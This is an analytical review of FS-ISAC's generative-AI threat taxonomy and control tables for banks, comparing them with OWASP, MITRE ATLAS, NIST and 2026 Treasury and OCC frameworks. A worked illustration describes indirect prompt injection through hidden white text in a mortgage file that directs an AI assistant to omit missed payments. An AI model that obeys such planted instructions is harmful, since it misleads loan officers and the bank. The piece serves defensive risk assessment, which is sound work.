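FS-ISAC's controls fit this fraud poorly. Its deepfake table lists only two, although FS-ISAC credits its paper with "comprehensive defensive controls" for deepfakes in a comparison with NIST's AI risk framework. The first, building deepfake detection into identity checks, suits a new customer opening an account by video. The second, preventing manipulation by fake identities, restates the goal. For social engineering, FS-ISAC adds simulated attacks, awareness training and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). None of the technical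 measures would have stopped Molesini, who gave a genuine order on his own authority after a call that no identity check covered.

FS-ISAC gives more useful advice in the companion paper. It acknowledges that detectors tend to handle only one medium, such as audio, and that an attacker with the same detector can adjust a fake until it passes. It recommends training staff to follow established procedures. For a large transfer, a sensible procedure would be to call the executive back on a number from the bank's own directory, and this would have to apply to the chairman too.

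### The malicious-code rating

FS-ISAC rates "LLM generated malicious code" low, explaining that the risk is low unless a firm runs LLM-generated code in its applications without security testing. That explanation describes a bank's own programmers using a coding assistant carelessly, so the rating doesn't appear to measure the threat from malware that criminals write with AI.

Two of the four controls, testing generated code before use and checking open-source packages for flaws, apply to the bank's own software. The other two, intrusion prevention on individual computers and limits on which programs may run, would also work against a criminal's malware. The catalogue codes in this row belong to phishing. The paper therefore does not rate attackers' use of AI to write code, and the "low" rating does not cover it.

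### AI that finds software flaws

The larger omission is AI that finds software flaws and works out how to exploit them, which none of the 15 categories covers. The companion paper comes closest, with a short passage on fuzzing, a testing method that feeds malformed input to software until something breaks. Newer fuzzers use machine learning to try the most promising inputs first, and FS-ISAC warned that criminals could use them too. But its example is researchers who got ChatGPT to copy the websites of financial institutions, which is more useful for phishing than for finding flaws.

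FS-ISAC devoted an advisory to this threat on April 19, 2026. It told members that traditional approaches to managing vulnerabilities "no longer hold," because frontier models (the most capable ones) could find flaws and chain them into working attacks, using one flaw to reach the next.

A bank always has more known flaws than it can fix at once, so it ranks them, often by a standard severity score, and leaves the minor ones for later. That was reasonable when building an attack took skilled people a long time, because they would concentrate on the best openings. The advisory argues that if a model can do this work quickly and with little effort, minor flaws become worth attacking too, and scoring flaws one at a time misses what several of them can do together. AI can also match the software versions a bank is running against published lists of flaws, which turns the backlog into what FS-ISAC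 calls "a roadmap for targeted attacks."

The advisory listed nine actions for firms, including fixing internet-facing systems first, treating every flaw as one that someone is exploiting or soon will, and cutting repair times from weeks to days. In an undated update with 12 actions, FS-ISAC shortened the repair time to hours or days, depending on exposure and risk. It also lowered the limit on how far software should fall behind the current release, from two major versions to one. The new actions cover open-source software, high-risk accounts and AI agents.

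Some of this advice conflicts in practice. FS-ISAC wants firms to install fixes almost immediately but to delay adopting new open-source software in case it contains flaws. A fix often arrives as a new release, so a bank needs a way to tell an urgent fix from a routine upgrade. More automated testing, which the update recommends, would help.

#### How strong the evidence is

FS-ISAC based the April advisory on "recent announcements," without naming a model or giving figures. The update draws on the experience of members with access to frontier models, which is better evidence, but it contains no counts of flaws or attacks. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), from the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, is more explicit about its evidence. It acknowledges that data on real-world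 use are limited, but judges that the available evidence consistently shows the models can find large numbers of flaws, a significant proportion of them of high or critical severity.

The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. On August 31, its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bankers that frontier AI might change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk (Financial Stability Board, 2026). He asked governments to support the safe release of models, and financial firms to make sure that they and their main technology suppliers could recover from an attack.

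*Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reported that Bailey called this risk the most immediate concern facing the global financial system. In the board's press release, the phrase comes in a paragraph about frontier AI, after warnings about government debt, private credit and high asset prices. It more likely means the most immediate of the dangers from AI than the most immediate danger to the whole system.

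Martin also gives the best reason for doubt, which is that as of September 1 nobody had observed widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws, even though companies such as Microsoft were issuing more patches. When a model finds a flaw and the software's owner fixes it, the software becomes safer. In October, for instance, companies hurried to repair the programming language PHP after OpenAI and Google models had found flaws in it. But publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, which leaves firms that patch slowly exposed.

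Later warnings are more alarming but hard to check. Arnold reports that the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI cyberattacks in a single month had outnumbered those of the previous six months combined. That count depends on what qualifies as an AI attack and does not measure damage. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, has said that models such as Anthropic's Mythos raised cybersecurity risk tenfold, though he seems to have meant the figure as emphasis rather than as a measurement.

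In a June 2026 note, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) worries less about new types of attack than about existing ones becoming faster and more widespread, a problem made worse because financial firms share infrastructure and suppliers. This view is persuasive, and it supports FS-ISAC's advice to install patches that already exist, which is worthwhile even if the forecasts prove exaggerated. Emergency repairs to everything are harder to justify because rushed changes can themselves cause failures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* reports that Bailey similarly expects faster patching to create operational problems if testing and recovery don't keep up. FS-ISAC therefore improved its advice when it tied its deadlines to exposure and risk.

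AI may also weaken encryption, another threat from outside the firm that the 15 categories do not cover. Most banks plan to start updating their encryption in 2030, in time for quantum computers that could break current methods. According to Arnold, the Bank of England has asked financial institutions for the first time to make this work a priority. Anthropic has reported that its AI found an algorithm that could in theory break lattice-based encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The company said the calculation would cost too much to affect current security systems in practice.

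## Risk ratings, controls and links to MITRE, OWASP and NIST

Near the end of its paper, FS-ISAC turns the taxonomy into 18 control tables for security teams. Each table has one row that lists, in order, a threat and its codes in outside catalogues, a weakness from CWE (a catalogue of software weaknesses), controls, and a rating of the inherent risk.

The table for denial of service shows how this should work. The threat has a medium rating and the code LLM04 in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of security risks. Its code in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, is AML.T0029. The weakness is CWE-770, which describes software that allocates resources without a limit. The controls therefore limit requests and tokens per minute and monitor the model's use.

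The 18 tables do not match the 15 categories one to one. FS-ISAC gives three tables each to insecure design and criminals' use of GenAI, and two to data leakage. It combines toxicity and societal biases in one table, and adds tables for evasion and copilots (assistants built into other software). Excessive agency, third-party compromise and ethics have no table.

### The ratings

| Inherent risk | Threats |
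|---|---|
| High | Insecure plug-ins; software supply chain compromise; deepfakes; social engineering; multi-modal models; copilots |
| Medium | Denial of service; evasion |
| Low | Malicious advertising in a model's answers; malicious code written by an LLM; model theft |
| Medium for an outside model, high for an open-source model run in-house | Prompt injection; toxicity and societal biases |
| High for a shared outside model, medium for an open-source model run in-house | Exposure of sensitive information and intellectual property; privacy leakage |
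| Medium for an outside model, low for an open-source model run in-house | Tampering with API messages |
| Medium without fact-checking, low with it | Hallucinations |
| Low, or medium if the firm uses fine-tuned models | Training data poisoning |

For five threats, the rating depends on where the model runs. FS-ISAC rates prompt injection lower for an outside model because the provider patches it against new attacks, while open-source models, in FS-ISAC's view, have no built-in defenses. It rates data leakage higher for an outside model that many organizations share, because the bank's prompts leave its network and the provider may keep them.

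Moving a model in-house therefore raises two of a bank's risk ratings and lowers three. This comparison is probably the most useful part of the ratings for a bank choosing between an in-house and a rented model, although the paper never sets the two side by side. A bank can also narrow the difference between them by putting its own filters in front of an open-source model, or by renting a dedicated model instead of a shared one, which FS-ISAC recommends as a control.

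#### The risk matrix

FS-ISAC says its ratings follow a risk matrix that combines likelihood with exposure, each rated low, moderate or high. The resulting risk is low if both are low, moderate if only one is low, and high if neither is low. A moderate result appears as "medium" in the tables.

The rows give no scores for likelihood or exposure, only a short reason for some of the ratings. But the matrix is simple enough to show which scores each rating requires, and several of the low ratings then look wrong. FS-ISAC rates model theft low because of a lack of known cases, which supports only a low likelihood score. The low rating also requires low exposure, yet the paper's definition of exposure includes economic losses, so the matrix gives medium for a firm that owns a valuable model. Malicious advertising has the same problem, because it is rated low on the grounds that it had appeared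 only in Bing Chat, which also concerns only likelihood.

For poisoning, difficulty of detection supports neither low score and arguably increases exposure, because a poisoned model stays in use for longer.

Some ratings also mix inherent risk with residual risk. Fact-checking is a control, so "low with fact-checking" describes the risk that remains after a control is applied. The provider's patches in the prompt injection rating and the "known mitigations" that help keep evasion at medium are also controls. A bank that starts from these ratings and then subtracts the same controls will count those controls twice. The copilot rating avoids this problem because it describes what can happen "without controls."

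### An illustration: a hidden instruction in a customer's file

To see how the tables work in practice, suppose a bank's AI assistant summarizes each mortgage application for a loan officer. The bank rents the model from a provider. One applicant uploads a document that contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to leave missed payments out of the summary.

**Category.** This is indirect prompt injection, and its goal is what FS-ISAC calls an integrity violation. If the applicant hides the instruction in a photograph instead, the attack also fits the table for multi-modal models. The rating in that table is high wherever the model runs, so the same harm can be rated differently depending on the file format.

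For the weakness, the table gives CWE-94, which covers software that lets outsiders influence the code it generates. The match is loose because the assistant generates a paragraph of English, not code. CWE has since added a closer match, CWE-1427, which covers applications that put outside input into a prompt without neutralizing it.

The table lists 12 controls, and many of them do little against this attack. Role-based access restricts who may use the assistant, but the applicant never logs in. Parameterized queries protect a database that the attack does not touch. Security testing of the output looks for flaws in code, and requiring users to approve tasks has no effect on an assistant that only writes summaries. The useful controls are filters and trained detectors, if the bank runs them on uploaded files as well as typed prompts. Markers that separate the document from the bank's instructions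 help somewhat, as does red teaming, in which the bank's own testers attack the system. Human review helps only if the loan officer compares the summary with another source.

The table rates the inherent risk as medium because an outside provider manages the model. Using the matrix, the bank might instead rate it as high. Any applicant can try the attack for free and has a reason to, so the likelihood is at least moderate, and a series of bad mortgages would be at least a moderate exposure.

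FS-ISAC gives no formula for residual risk and leaves the firm to work it out. If the bank receives 20,000 applications a year, one in 1,000 contains a hidden instruction, and the technical controls stop nine attacks in ten, then two false summaries a year reach loan officers. If the officers check payment histories against a credit bureau's report and catch nine errors in ten, a false summary misleads the bank about once every five years.

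A bank might accept that, but it would find it harder to accept two false summaries a year from an assistant that approves mortgages itself, with no officer to check them. With these numbers, the credit bureau's report helps as much as all the technical controls together, though the table does not mention such checks.

### What each catalogue contributes

The catalogues serve different people. CWE lists the faults that developers have to fix, and its companion, CAPEC, lists the attack patterns that exploit them. In the supply chain table, for instance, CWE-502 covers software that rebuilds objects from untrusted data, and CAPEC-586 covers the injection of a malicious object.

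MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, runs two catalogues for analysts who look for intruders. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems generally. According to ISMS.online's *Key Takeaways from NIST's New Guidance on Adversarial AI Threats*, ATLAS collects real-world techniques used against AI at each stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to impact. OWASP's ranking helps managers decide what to fix first. NIST's attack taxonomy, AI 100-2, provides definitions and seven of the controls in the tables for prompt injection and poisoning.

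The table for privacy leakage also uses LINDDUN, a method from the Belgian university KU Leuven for finding privacy threats in a system's design. The threats LINDDUN covers include non-compliance, which can occur at a bank without an attacker.

Linking these catalogues was a sensible aim and is still needed. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) still describes security guidance as fragmented and counts ATLAS and OWASP among the partial solutions, though Cisco had a reason to stress the gaps because it was introducing its own framework.

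### Codes that point to the wrong attack

A bank can use the codes to look up detection rules or check whether its security tools cover a threat, so a wrong code can lead its analysts to look for the wrong thing.

The most serious case is prompt injection. FS-ISAC links it to ATT&CK's T1221, template injection, in which an Office document loads a malicious template from elsewhere. An analyst monitoring for T1221 would watch Word files and miss what happens inside a chatbot. ATLAS has a code for prompt injection, AML.T0051, but the table includes no ATLAS codes. The omission is strange because the table for multi-modal models cites ATLAS for jailbreaks and for extracting a model's instructions.

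The evasion table lists the OWASP and ATLAS codes for training data poisoning, although evasion leaves the model unchanged and ATLAS has a separate code for it, AML.T0015. The poisoning table's only listed weakness, CWE-1039, describes evasion instead, because it concerns models that mishandle manipulated inputs.

The phishing codes in the malicious-code table, including those for weaknesses, match the ones in the social engineering table, so someone probably copied the row and changed only the controls and rating. Toxicity has supply chain codes. These make some sense if a vendor's training data caused the problem, but they do not help anyone recognize a toxic answer.

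Other errors are only typographical. "AML.10025," under sensitive information, should be AML.T0025, the code for exfiltration via cyber means. The CAPEC entry for API message manipulation is missing its number, 384, which appears in a link in the paper's notes.

### Updating the codes

FS-ISAC used OWASP's 2023 numbering, and OWASP has renumbered its list twice since. The Cyber Panel (2025) gives the 2025 codes, and SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications* gives the order of the 2026 edition, which OWASP published in August. The table below converts the main codes. The last column gives a better ATLAS code where FS-ISAC's is missing or wrong.

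| Threat | OWASP 2023 (in the paper) | OWASP 2025 | OWASP 2026 | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | LLM01 | AML.T0051 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | LLM06 | LLM02 | LLM02 | AML.T0025 |
| Excessive agency | LLM08 | LLM06 | LLM03 | AML.T0053 |
| Supply chain | LLM05 | LLM03 | LLM04 | AML.T0010 |
| Poisoning | LLM03 | LLM04 | LLM05 | AML.T0020 |
| Denial of service, now "unbounded consumption" | LLM04 | LLM10 | LLM06 | AML.T0029 |
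| Hallucinations, now "misinformation" | LLM09 | LLM09 | LLM07 | No direct match |
| Model theft | LLM10 | No category | No category | AML.T0048.004 |
| Evasion | LLM03, in error | No category | No category | AML.T0015 |

OWASP reassigns its codes between editions, so a code needs a year to identify a risk. LLM06 was sensitive information disclosure in 2023 and excessive agency in 2025, and is now unbounded consumption. FS-ISAC prints each risk's name beside its code, so readers can still tell which risk it meant.

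The paper uses nine of the ten risks on OWASP's 2023 list. It leaves out LLM02, insecure output handling, in which an application passes a model's output to other software without checking it, but the detailed taxonomy describes this problem under insecure design. OWASP now ranks insecure output handling tenth. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition kept the ten categories of 2025 but moved eight of them, and excessive agency rose to third as applications gave models more tools.

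OWASP also tested its 2026 ranking against thousands of real incidents (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026). Prompt injection stayed first even though the data contained few cases of it. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect," meaning that defenses are working. FS-ISAC, by contrast, took a lack of model theft incidents as evidence of low risk. Both inferences need more evidence, because attacks may also be missing from the data when victims do not notice them. Comparing incident rates for similar applications with and without the defenses would be more informative.

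OWASP released a separate top ten for AI agents in December 2025. A bank whose assistant can take actions should check both lists, since the agent list covers problems such as tool misuse in more detail. OWASP also publishes a "crosswalk" that links its guidance to other security and compliance frameworks. If OWASP keeps it up to date, banks will have less need for the fixed codes in a 2024 PDF.

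The paper relies on the 2023 edition of NIST AI 100-2, which NIST replaced in 2025. One change affects the four attacker goals that FS-ISAC borrowed. FS-ISAC's fourth goal is "abuse" through indirect injection, but a presentation on the taxonomy by NIST's Apostol Vassilev lists the fourth goal as "misuse," which means deliberately getting around the restrictions a system's owner has placed on its use. A customer who jailbreaks a bank's chatbot fits "misuse" better than "abuse," so a bank should not treat the two labels as interchangeable.

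### The claim to go beyond NIST

FS-ISAC lists eight areas in which it considers its paper stronger than NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, including hallucinations, copilots, deepfakes and the software supply chain. The comparison is not quite fair, because the NIST framework organizes the management of AI into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and was never meant as a list of attacks. NIST covers attacks in a separate document, AI 100-2. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* describes the framework, released in January 2023, as voluntary guidance for all industries.

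FS-ISAC's claim about hallucinations was reasonable when FS-ISAC made it, but it became outdated in July 2024, when NIST published a generative AI profile that covers them under the name "confabulation." The profile also covers synthetic media and components from outside suppliers, so FS-ISAC's advantage on deepfakes and the supply chain has shrunk. FS-ISAC still offers more practical detail on some topics, such as invented software packages.

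Other parts of the claim conflict with the paper's tables. FS-ISAC claims comprehensive controls for multi-modal models as well as for deepfakes, but in the multi-modal table it recommends only human review and says that specific controls are still in development. It also calls NIST's approach to privacy "academic" and its own pragmatic, yet in the privacy table it recommends fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a provider compute on data without decrypting it but is still very slow for large models.

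### Two frameworks from 2026

On February 19, 2026, the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework and a lexicon of AI terms, according to ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026). The new framework adapts the NIST framework for finance and has 230 control objectives. Its publisher is the Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations. More than 100 financial organizations took part in the work.

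A firm begins with a questionnaire that places it in one of four stages of AI adoption. Schneider Downs' *Navigating the Cyber Risk Institute's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* lists 21 objectives for the first stage, 126 for the second, 193 for the third and all 230 for the fourth. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) divides the 230 into 81 for govern, 47 for map, 59 for measure and 43 for manage. Each objective comes with five example controls and four examples of evidence that would show an auditor the controls work. FS-ISAC's tables are harder to audit because they have no such examples of evidence.

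The objectives mostly describe processes. Under Govern 6.1.1, as Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) summarizes it, a firm should have a process for evaluating and selecting outside AI technology, including its security. That would help the bank in the illustration choose a provider, but it would not specify a control such as scanning uploaded files for hidden text. KPMG, which contributed to the framework and sells related services, says the framework is neither a risk assessment nor an exhaustive catalogue of risks. The framework can therefore complement a list of threats but not replace it.

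The framework is voluntary, but ZwillGen expects it to become a reference point in examinations, audits and contracts. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* adds that state regulators look to such guidance to understand good practice.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued a framework for its own examiners on November 4. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) is about ordinary AI, which the agency now calls "super intelligence" in line with a recent executive order. The framework has 16 components in six groups and sets no requirements. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves with it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

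The OCC's approach to risk is nevertheless better than FS-ISAC's. It suggests classifying each use of AI by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank gives it, and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less, so in the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors, including whether a decision is reversible and how sensitive the data is. It also notes that examiners may treat an agent's permissions as part of the attack surface, the places where an attacker can try to get in.

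The OCC's factors capture risks that the ratings in the 18 tables miss. If the bank in the illustration let its assistant approve mortgages, FS-ISAC's prompt injection rating would stay at medium because the same provider would still run the model. Under the OCC's approach, the added authority would raise the risk. A bank could sensibly take its list of threats and controls from FS-ISAC and use the OCC's factors to rate the threats.
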